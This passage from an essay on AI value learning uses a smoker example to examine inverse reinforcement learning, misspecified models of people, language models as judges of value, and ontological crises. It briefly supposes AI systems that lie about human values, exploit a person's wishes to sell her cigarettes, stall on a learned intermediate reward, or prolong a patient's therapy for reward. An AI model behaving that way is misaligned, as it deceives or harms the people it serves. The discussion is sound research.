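A remark to her doctor probably belongs near the bottom of the table, and one to a fellow smoker near the top.

Repeating a statement may add little evidence. Suppose $q$ is 0.6 and she tells the same doctor at ten appointments that she wants to stop smoking. If she wants to please the doctor at one appointment, she probably wants to at all of them, so the odds should stay close to 1.5 to 1. An observer who treats the ten remarks as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and gets 58 to 1. Giving a friend $500 to keep unless she stopped smoking would be better evidence, because few people would risk that much money just to be polite.

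Even a sincere remark can mislead. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with Owain Evans, notes that people's feedback is often biased, as their behaviour is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that the order of the questions can change how they describe their own values. The smoker can also report only the mistakes she has noticed. Someone on the wrong electricity tariff may overpay for years without ever saying she regrets it.

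### What other people say about her

Other people sometimes notice what the principal misses. The designer could assume that a choice is a mistake if most people who know the facts call it irrational. This assumption would also rule out the degenerate explanations, since nobody believes them.

However, people agree least in the cases where a successor most needs their help. For example, the people who judged the three restaurant meals for Evans and colleagues were almost evenly split. What the judges know also limits their agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that most people have a poor intuitive grasp of them.

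Judges may also mistake a difference in taste for an error. If a principal climbs dangerous mountains, relatives who have never wanted to climb might unanimously call her irrational. And if ten of the smoker's friends have read the same health leaflet, their agreement provides little more evidence than one friend's opinion.

The principal could have a say in who interprets her and how. *New year, new research agenda post* proposes modelling people in a way that captures their preferences, including those about how they are modelled. The smoker might ask the successor to give more weight to what she says on a Sunday morning than to what she does at a party, and to ignore her mother's opinion. This would protect her from other people's tastes, but the successor would still have to decide whether the request was itself a mistake.

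### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers studied how to interpret strangers long before anyone wanted to program a machine to do it. Donald Davidson argued that we can work out what a speaker means only by assuming that most of his beliefs are true and that his beliefs and desires largely fit together, an assumption known as the principle of charity. Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if these predictions are reliable.

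*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a similar calculation that Orseau and others published in 2018. The observer works out the probability that a system is an agent and the probability that it is "just a device". An agent usually takes the best action for its goal, but acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Goals with shorter descriptions start with higher probabilities.

In the smoker's case, acting at random means tossing a coin. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, a woman who wants to smoke does so on purpose 60% of the time and by chance another 20%, which gives the observed 80%. A woman who wants to abstain smokes at most half the time, even with $\varepsilon=1$. The assumption therefore excludes the self-thwarter, who does worse than chance.

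Unfortunately, it also counts against a woman who wants to quit smoking and usually fails. If she smokes on eight evenings out of ten, the evidence favours the conclusion that she wants to smoke by about 7 to 1, even if we assume that someone who wants to quit is as erratic as the model allows. If she smokes on 80 evenings out of a hundred, the evidence favours it by more than 200 million to 1.

Charity works better when the observer applies it to more of her life. Suppose she also buys nicotine gum, avoids a friend who smokes and apologises to her children. These actions and her remark all make sense if she wants to quit and finds it hard, whereas each needs a separate explanation if she wants to smoke. People seem to decide such cases in much this way, which is probably the best argument for charity as a source of assumptions.

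But too much charity leads back to a degenerate explanation, because a completely charitable observer would conclude that the smoker had never made a mistake. Davidson's interpreter is partly protected against this because he assumes that the speaker agrees with him about most things. If he extends this assumption from beliefs to desires, he will not suppose that the smoker's only aim is to smoke on exactly these eight evenings. However, he will tend to assume that the principal resembles him, which could be a serious problem if he has never smoked.

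Another way to be charitable is to treat apparent mistakes as a sensible use of a limited brain, or as behaviour that suited our ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann say this could in theory explain many biases, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Goals that an agent pursues efficiently

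Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about how much one can learn from behaviour. She wants a mathematical test of whether a policy belongs to an agent at all. The test looks for a goal that the policy pursues well and that is not contrived to fit it. In outline, if the agent's beliefs are known, a goal $U$ has the score

$$\text{score}(U)=\min_{\pi'} K(\pi')-K(U),$$

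where $K$ is again the length of the shortest description, and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies that do at least as well by $U$ as the observed policy. A goal scores highly if it is short to state but achieving it as well as the principal does takes a long program.

Suppose the smoker manages to find cigarettes everywhere, even in a foreign town where the shops have closed. Say that any program that did as well would need 5,000 bits, and that it takes 200 bits to describe the goal of having cigarettes. That goal then scores 4,800. The degenerate explanations do much worse:

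- If her goal is to do exactly what she does, describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing her policy, so the score is close to zero.
- If she wants nothing, every program does equally well, including the shortest one, so the score is again no more than about zero.
- If she wants to avoid cigarettes and always fails, a very short program that sits still does better than she does. The score is about –200.

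This shows that a preference for simple explanations can be useful after all, if the observer also requires competence. But that requirement is a normative assumption, and it can mislead the observer about the smoker. She may be very good at getting cigarettes and very bad at giving them up, as people with addictions often are. The observer would then infer from the score that her goal is to smoke. If she stays at home with a packet in reach, the score provides almost no evidence about her goal, because a program that always smokes is about as short as the description of the goal.

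Kosoy also points out that one could presumably infer an agent's goal almost perfectly only if the agent's score were unboundedly high. Such an agent already acts optimally, so a successor could not improve on it. For a less capable principal, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better. She suggests giving the successor another advantage, such as more possible actions or faster computers. This could help a principal who lacks time or information, but it doesn't correct a wrongly inferred goal.

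Kosoy also conjectured that any two goals that make the same ideal behaviour optimal are equivalent in a certain local sense, but conceded after a reader's question that this was "obviously false" as stated. If the agent's true goal is changed so that everything following some action the agent never takes is worth zero, the same behaviour is still optimal. For example, if the smoker has never tried hypnosis, her behaviour may not show what its results would be worth to her. Kosoy thinks other versions of the conjecture might be true.

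Some people object that humans are too inconsistent to count as agents. She replies that asking whether a machine serves somebody's values already assumes that the person has reasonably definite values. She compares this assumption to talking about the sun's centre of mass, which is useful to astronomers even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a fair general defence of treating people as agents, but the smoker's case depends on details that this approximation leaves out.

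In their own sketch, the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann look at how an agent decides rather than how well it does. If a designer assumes that a person's goal is whatever she treats as a reason to act when she deliberates, then Alice is acting on a goal, and her program shows whether she wants to win, provided the observer can tell what its parts represent. They note that in practice we would watch her play other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret people this way.

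### From one value to another

People care about many things that they never get a chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things that almost everyone values, such as health.

He proposes that machines should infer values from other values in the same way. His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would miss that she wants to avoid the flu, which is the value that would help predict what else she wants. In his formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is

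$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth to her in itself. The impact on another outcome $x$ is the difference that she believes $o$ makes to the probability of $x$, multiplied by how much better $x$ is for her than its absence.

Suppose an observer has learned from the smoker's other habits that she considers serious illness 20 units worse than health. A cigarette habit is worth 2.4 units to her in itself, and she believes it raises her risk of illness by 5 percentage points. Its total value to her is then 2.4 – 1 = 1.4. If the true increase is 30 points, correcting her belief changes the total to 2.4 – 6 = –3.6. The observer can predict this reversal without having seen her refuse a cigarette.

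An explanation in which each of her actions is its own reward cannot do this, and the observer can't use it to conclude anything about scorpions. But the links between values do not rule out the self-thwarter. If we reverse the sign of every $r$, every $V$ changes sign too, and we get a woman who wants to be ill and consistently fails to act on it. The observer can use the links to extend an assumption about a few values to many others, but still needs an initial assumption, such as that people prefer health to illness.

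The links also don't determine which total the successor should use. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone to smoke if that person smokes only because of a false belief about the risk. The method also assumes that the principal's values fit together as means and ends, which is least certain for a principal who contradicts herself.

People can also supply the starting point as a list of values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the names of the relevant values as given. They then learn what each value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested the approach on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network based on Shanghai's. A list excludes contrived goals because nobody would put them on it. But their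 method relies partly on standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose optimally. If the list for the smoker contained pleasure and health, the method would infer a large weight on pleasure from eight cigarettes in ten evenings.

### Judgements stored in language models

Language models learn from the enormous number of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong in novels, advice columns, court reports and other human text. A model can be used to explain why a man is running after a bus without anyone writing down the assumptions behind the answer. Language models may therefore be able to supply the assumptions that value learning has been missing.

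Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a case of this kind about GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year. He recalled that MIRI researchers used to stress how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and his wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom fills a cauldron until it floods the room a fairly realistic picture of AI.

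Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally did what he meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as a value function about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement. He stressed that people could now consult these judgements openly. A machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or keep silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI researchers had expected machines to misunderstand them.

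According to Barnett, the MIRI researchers hold that making a machine care about human values was always a harder problem than making it understand them. He quotes Soares as saying that most of the difficulty lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". Soares also recalled people arguing that an AI could obviously read Wikipedia and work out what people mean by value. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early. Barnett replied that MIRI had presented both problems as hard, and quoted Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

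Barnett seems right that a usable store of human judgements is real progress on the problem of missing assumptions. But as Soares warned, understanding what people want does not create a motive to provide it. A cigarette manufacturer's marketing department may understand better than anyone how much its customers want to quit. A model could accurately predict that most people would say the smoker wants to quit, and a successor could use that prediction to sell her more cigarettes.

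A year later, Barnett put more weight on how language models behave. He argued that they usually carry out instructions as users intend, instead of taking them disastrously literally. This is evidence about what the models do as well as what they know, and it counts against the story of the broom. But it doesn't settle what to do for an inconsistent principal. If the smoker asks for cigarettes, her intention is clear, and a system that follows it will buy them.

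A model's judgement may also be good enough for answering questions but not for guiding a powerful search. Suppose a model judges plans well but rates one bad plan in a thousand above any good one. Someone who asks about a single plan will rarely notice. A successor that searches 5,000 plans for the highest rated has a 99% chance of finding at least one of these bad plans, and it will then choose one. Barnett mentions a related difficulty called edge instantiation, in which the option that scores best by a stated goal is an extreme case that nobody intended. He argues that demanding better than human judgement is unreasonable. That may be so for a model that gives advice, but a successor that searches this hard is much more likely to be misled by rare errors in the same judgement.

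The judgements may also be consistently wrong in one direction. Liu and others reported in 2024 that language models assumed people were more rational than they are. A successor that relied on such a model would too often read the smoker's eight cigarettes as a considered choice. Later models may do better, but greater ability alone would not necessarily remove the fault, since a model could learn it from human writers who overestimate each other's rationality.

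A language model may be most useful for estimating numbers that a designer would otherwise have to guess, such as how many smokers want to quit and how often contented smokers tell a doctor they want to quit. If it puts the share who want to quit at 70% and $q$ at 0.3, the smoker's remark raises the odds from 7 to 3 to 7 to 1. These figures describe smokers in general, so they could still mislead the successor about an unusual smoker.

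### Judging the judges

The smoker's remark was informative only because the observer already had a value for $q$. To measure $q$, a researcher would have to find smokers who are happy to carry on and count how many of them claim otherwise. But the researcher would have to identify these smokers without relying on their own answers. Their friends might know, but friends make mistakes too, so the researcher would also need an error rate for the friends. The same problem arises with a language model trained on what friends have written.

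Every statement or judgement is itself behaviour, and someone has to assume how it relates to the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few minimal assumptions, the rest can be learned from data. Their hope is reasonable because some assumptions are much safer than others. For example, hardly anyone would object to a successor that assumed the smoker prefers health to illness.

Different sources can also check each other if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the smoker's remark favours the view that she wants to quit by 3 to 1, and her sister's opinion favours it by 2 to 1. If their errors are independent, together they favour it by 6 to 1. If her sister is only repeating what the smoker told her, they still favour it by only 3 to 1. We can't tell from the two statements alone which is the case.

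More evidence can also worsen the error caused by a wrong assumption here. If the designer sets $q$ at 0.3 when it is really 0.9, a remark that reveals nothing produces odds of 3 to 1. Three repetitions raise the odds to 81 to 1 if the successor counts each one as new evidence.

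## Checking how much a wrong model of the principal distorts the result

Misspecification is the mismatch between a designer's model of the principal and how the principal actually chooses. No designer can remove it entirely, but it does more damage in some cases than others.

### One wrong number

Suppose the observer knows that a cigarette gives the smoker 2.4 of pleasure at once and that she smokes on 80% of evenings. The harm $c$ comes one step later, and with discount parameter $k$ it counts for only $c/(1+k)$ when she decides. The 80% fixes the difference between the pleasure and the discounted harm at ln 4, so

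$$c=(2.4-\ln 4)(1+k)\approx 1.01\,(1+k).$$

The full value of a cigarette to her is 2.4 minus all of the harm.

| Assumed $k$ | Inferred harm | Full value of a cigarette | Predicted smoking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +1.4 | 80% |
| 1 | 2.0 | +0.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.0 | –0.6 | 80% |
| 5 | 6.1 | –3.7 | 80% |

Every row fits the evenings equally well, but the sign flips near $k=1.4$.

An error of 1 in $k$ changes the full value by only about 1, so in one sense this inference is stable. But a successor deciding whether to hand her a cigarette needs to know whether that value is positive or negative. If her true $k$ is 5, the observer can be wrong by 3 and still get the sign right, but if it is 1.5, even a slight underestimate gives the wrong sign. The $k$ at which the sign flips also depends on the pleasure, moving to about 2.3 if the pleasure is 2 and to about 0.9 if it is 3.

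### Good predictions from the wrong goals

In an essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans list other things an observer may get wrong about a person, including what she can do, what she knows and what she is planning. For example, someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. If someone keeps forgetting and resetting her password, an observer who assumes that people remember everything might conclude that she likes resetting passwords.

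A wrong model causes more trouble when the person makes long plans. Suppose she spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how she plans, it may get two days wrong and so do worse than the false model. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to object that the way she works would reveal her goal, but they note that language models built on grammatical trees predicted the next word less well than simpler models that ignored grammar.

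They also calculated what an observer would infer about someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1. If the observer assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise, then after six days he is very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 to her. When she finally does the work, his estimate returns roughly to where it started, because he can explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

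One model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer goals worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves this with a small numerical example, restated here with nine smokers. Three want to keep smoking, and two of them buy a carton while the third buys a packet. Six want to quit, and two of them buy a packet while the other four buy nicotine gum. Model A has these proportions right. Model B wrongly assumes that two thirds of those who want to quit buy a packet and one third buy gum. The nine purchases are four times as probable under model A as under model B.

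Now an observer who starts with even odds has to infer each smoker's goal from the purchase. Cartons and gum give the goal away under both models, so only the three packets matter. Under model A, each packet buyer is equally likely to have either goal, so the probability of getting all three right is 1/8, or 0.125. Under model B, a packet buyer wants to quit with probability 2/3, and the figure is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148. (The published proof has an extra factor of 2/3 here, which must be a slip, since it would reverse the result.)

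Model B does better because two errors cancel. Two thirds of these smokers want to quit, so the even starting odds were wrong, and B's mistake about gum happens to offset that error. With the right starting odds, model A would score 0.148 and model B only 0.128. Correcting one part of a model while another part stays wrong can therefore make the inferred goals less accurate.

Milli and Dragan found a similar problem in data from 60 people who crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people only had to score well, while others knew that a learner would watch them and earn them a bonus. One simulated robot assumed that people acted only to score, and another assumed that they were teaching. The second assumption leads to stronger conclusions. If a robot assumes that a teacher would always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, it will conclude that the grass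 is forbidden when a person keeps to the path. But that person may just be walking, without trying to teach anything.

The robot that did not expect teaching was more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The model of teaching came from cognitive science and had parameters chosen to match these people, yet it fit only 70% of them better than the model that assumed no teaching. A mixture of the two models predicted their behaviour much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan conclude that it is safer to assume people aren't teaching, and they prove a version of this for any game in which the human and robot share a payoff: a robot that expects teaching and meets a person who isn't teaching never does better than a robot that expects none and meets a teacher.

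### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees that the goals inferred with it are nearly correct. They measured a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's true policy. The divergence is zero when both give every action the same probability, and it grows as the model gives lower probability to the actions the person actually takes.

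In general, a nearly correct model of a person does not guarantee a nearly correct inference of her reward. When actions are continuous, then for any data and any assumed model, one can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. In the paper's illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ sets whether she prefers high or low numbers. If she picks 0.7, the observer infers a high $\theta$. But suppose that people with $\theta$ near zero are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.7. If the window is narrow enough, they still hardly ever pick a number in it, so the model is almost right about them. Yet a $\theta$ near zero explains a pick of 0.7 far better than a high $\theta$ does.

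Such a person has to be biased at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, so Hong and colleagues think this unlikely in practice. They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average divergence over the states the person visits. Then, averaged over the data she might produce,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{m}\,D.$$

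The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downward at a rate of at least $m$ in both the true policy and the model. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a reward rises, it must not become more likely again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. They also assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right.

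In the bound, $D$ compares the model's predictions with the person's behaviour at her true reward. An observer who assumes $k=0$ can reproduce the smoker's 80% rate exactly by giving a cigarette a value of +1.4. But if its real value to her is –3.7, $D$ uses the model's prediction at that value, which is that she smokes about one evening in forty. The divergence is then large, and the theorem allows a large error. The observer cannot calculate $D$ without knowing what she wants, and a good fit to her behaviour does not show that $D$ is small.

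For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound $D$ by a multiple of the error in the assumed discount factor, but the multiple can be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound is 360, which is too loose to show that $D$ is small.

Their experiments gave a more favourable result, with small errors in the model leading to small errors in the inferred reward throughout. In three small grids, simulated people could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth more. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning.

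Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these players. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy, their estimate of the pad's position became more accurate. This is good evidence that improving a model usually helps, but the researchers knew which changes would improve theirs, and a designer modelling the smoker does not.

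*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a successor's performance with the learned reward. The expert can be slightly mistaken, as long as a single reward close to the true one explains what she does in every environment. Up to constant factors, the successor's loss then has two parts, one that shrinks with more demonstrations and the expert's own shortfall, which more data can't remove.

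A wrong $\beta$ can satisfy this condition, because it only multiplies all the rewards by a constant. The bound on the resulting shortfall grows with the square of the relative error, so it is a twenty-fifth as large for a 10% error as for a 50% error. A model that leaves out present bias does not satisfy the condition, because without discounting no single reward explains both what the smoker chooses in advance and what she does when the cigarette is in front of her. Even if it did, the guarantee would be weak in her case because her mistake is large. If a cigarette is really worth –3.7 to her, she loses about 2.9 an evening compared with never smoking.

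### Biases that reveal more

A bias can also help an observer who models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model irrational people by altering the equation that defines optimal behaviour, and show that these people can reveal more about their rewards than perfectly rational people can. They explain this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's policy reduces uncertainty about her reward.

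Suppose the harm from a cigarette is equally likely to be 1, 4, 6 or 12, the pleasure is again 2.4, and the smoker never acts at random. If she does not discount, she smokes when the harm is 1 and refuses otherwise, and she plans the same choices in advance. An observer learns 0.81 bits about the harm on average. If she discounts with $k=1$, she smokes when the harm is 1 and refuses when it is 6 or 12. When it is 4, she plans to refuse and then smokes. An observer who sees that reversal knows the harm is 4, so the average rises to 1.5 bits.

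The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. An observer who thinks the smoker doesn't discount, and sees only that she smoked, will conclude that the harm is 1 when it could be 4.

### Means mistaken for ends

De Font-Reaulx's example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated only to avoid the flu, showed that a learner can mistake a means for something a person wants in itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) found a case in which even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour. One might expect very little harm, since a successor that also values the steps towards a goal should still take them.

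The example has an ordinary state worth 0 per step, a stepping stone worth –1 and a goal worth a lot, say 100. An agent in the ordinary state rarely reaches the stepping stone, say on one attempt in a thousand. From there it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the ordinary state. A full round takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99, or about 0.1 per step, and no policy earns more per step.

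Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 instead of –1, because people like being close to the goal. Under this reward, a full round still earns about 0.1 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The successor therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is –1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever the learned reward for a state includes any fixed share of that state's long-run value, provided the goal is valuable enough and the stepping stone hard enough to reach.

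A common method for learning rewards can learn long-run value instead. It asks people to choose between short clips of behaviour and assumes that they compare only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider how promising the situation looks at the end, their choices reflect its long-run value. With unlimited data and one-step clips that link all the states, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and long-run value.

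Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung, where its learned reward was high. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A machine that had learned to value the one-minute successes might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. The smoker could have the same problem with nicotine patches, because she can use them every day but can quit for good only once.

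The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings. Still, the example shows that Hong and colleagues' bound on error in the reward parameters does not guarantee good performance. They declined to bound performance because some environments amplify small errors in the reward. In this example, an error of 6 on a scale from –1 to 100 was enough to harm performance.

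### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer of inferred goals should first refit the same data under rival models of the principal. For the smoker, these would include present bias, a failure to think of the cost, a false belief about the risk and a real liking for cigarettes. The reviewer should also vary guessed numbers, such as $k$, over their plausible range. Refitting exposes a conclusion that depends on one arbitrary choice, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share or an explanation that nobody listed.

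The rivals' parameters matter less than the decisions they support. Suppose that taking away the smoker's lighter would prevent one cigarette and annoy her by 1. With $k$ at 0 or 1, the successor should offer her a cigarette. With $k$ at 2, it should neither offer one nor take the lighter, and with $k$ at 5 it should take the lighter. If every plausible model supported the same action, their disagreement about $k$ would not matter here. (What to do when they still disagree is a question about acting under uncertainty.)

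This comparison covers only the decisions that the reviewer thought of, and a capable successor will face others, so it helps to simulate a successor that maximizes the learned reward and see where it ends up. If it stops on the top rung of a ladder, the fault is easy to spot. But Marklund and colleagues warn that fixing one such fault by hand may only lead the successor to stop at another intermediate step. The simulation also may not include the environment in which the fault appears.

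The reviewer can simulate principals with known goals and biases, run the whole inference on their behaviour, and increase each bias to see how fast the inferred goals go wrong, much as Hong and colleagues did. This can show that a method fails under quite mild short-sightedness. It does not test biases that the reviewer did not simulate, or show which of the simulated principals the real one resembles.

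The reviewer can also write down what each model predicts in a new environment before observing the principal there. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50 of the boring task, the model in which she enjoys the task predicts that she will ignore it. The new environments should differ from the old ones in ways that matter to the goals. Villin and colleagues prove that error can remain however many demonstrations the learner sees if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that no observed environment reveals. In a test on 1,000 unseen environments, the worst loss was 0.24 after learning from one environment, 0.20 after cycling through ten, and 0.13 when the learner chose among the ten. The simulated experts behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the test measured the effect of varying the environments, not the effect of a wrong model.

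Success in new environments does not show that the inferred goals are right. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He might do so because he expects to relapse whatever happens, not because he values smoking.

When rival models disagree, the reviewer can look for data that separate them. If the smoker chooses one step ahead, the four rows of the table predict that she will take the cigarette 80%, 63%, 55% and 46% of the time. The extremes are easy to tell apart, but it takes about 150 advance choices before the rates for $k=1$ and $k=2$ differ by two standard errors. The sign of the full value changes between these two models, at a rate of about 59%, so the reviewer should not use 50% as the dividing line. At $k=2$ she still chooses the cigarette more often than not, though it is bad for her on balance.

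Choosing the environment well can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In a set of 100 mazes, Villin and colleagues' method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that she had no preference among the ordinary squares.

The data must also follow the same person over time, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that most available records are snapshots of many people. If 80% of one group smoke when offered a cigarette and 46% of another group choose one in advance, the difference could arise because everyone is inconsistent in the same way, or because some people often reverse their choices and others never do. Even a complete record of one smoker's choices cannot test the assumption that her undiscounted total is what she wants.

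## Translating the principal's values into a better picture of the world

Suppose the smoker believes, as European physicians once did, that health depends on a balance of four humours. She has a cough, blames it on too much phlegm, and smokes to dry up the phlegm. A successor could infer all of this correctly and still not know how to help her, because she wants her humours in balance and its picture of her body contains no humours.

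An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and a better model may not include them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

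The crisis can occur even when the goal is stated precisely. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Its programmers can define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. But they may not know what their universe is ultimately made of, so they cannot say how the machine's eventual model will represent a carbon atom.

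De Blanc rejects defining an agent's goal in terms of its observations, even though these stay the same when its model changes, because a signal is only a proxy for what people want. Dewey rejected reward signals for much the same reason. The smoker wants to be well, and a drug that stopped her noticing the cough would not make her well.

### Matching two models of a corridor

De Blanc's own method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. A matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $x$, and a matrix $A$ holds the probabilities of each observation given the new state.

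The old model is $O_0$ and the new one is $O_1$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, a probability distribution over the states $t$ of the old one. If $U$ scores the old states, the new score is the average

$$U'(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U(t).$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names their states have. If the models are nearly identical in structure, it should pair their states off almost exactly. De Blanc therefore adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from the old model to the new one, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. The two maps are the ones that minimize

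$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ adds up the KL divergences over all states, treating each model's own predictions as the truth. (The published formula has an extra factor in both observation terms, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

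He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search from ten random starting points found several solutions, and the best gave the map below. The last column shows how the same map would translate a different goal, standing in the third of the four places.

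| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent keeps its original goal and walks to the new right end, as most people would expect. The goal survives because the agent can see the ends. If the map sent the new right end to one of the old middle places, the old model would assign zero probability to what the agent sees there, and the total would be infinite.

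The middle place in the new corridor has no counterpart in the old one, and the two models simulate each other badly there. Moving left from the middle takes the agent to place 2, but simulating this move in the old model gives place 2 a probability of only about 0.36 and the left end about 0.51. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old corridor, where every place comes back as itself at least 85% of the time, but the middle of the new corridor does so only 28% of the time.

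Averaging can also hide a conflict. If the agent's old goal scored place 2 at –10 and place 3 at +10, the middle place would score about –0.1. The agent would treat it as neutral, though nothing in its old goal supports that. There is no fact about which old place the middle one "really" is, so the probabilities in $\phi$ can't represent uncertainty about it, even though they look as if they do.

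De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It does not cover continuous models, models with different time steps, or an agent whose sensors or limbs change. He also suggests that one might score only some states of a single model and have the agent generalize to the rest. He asks how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since a machine that serves them may need the answer.

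### Values about things the principal never sees

A map based only on structure and observations cannot distinguish states that look and behave alike. Suppose both corridors also contained an invisible ghost, happy or sad, that never affected anything else. Swapping "happy" and "sad" in the map would leave de Blanc's total unchanged, so an agent that wanted the ghost to be happy could want it to be sad after the translation.

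People often value things they will never observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables, quantities that a model infers but never observes directly. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out. Someone else might pay to have her name etched on a spacecraft's plaque, and never learn that the spacecraft left the solar system with the plaque blank.

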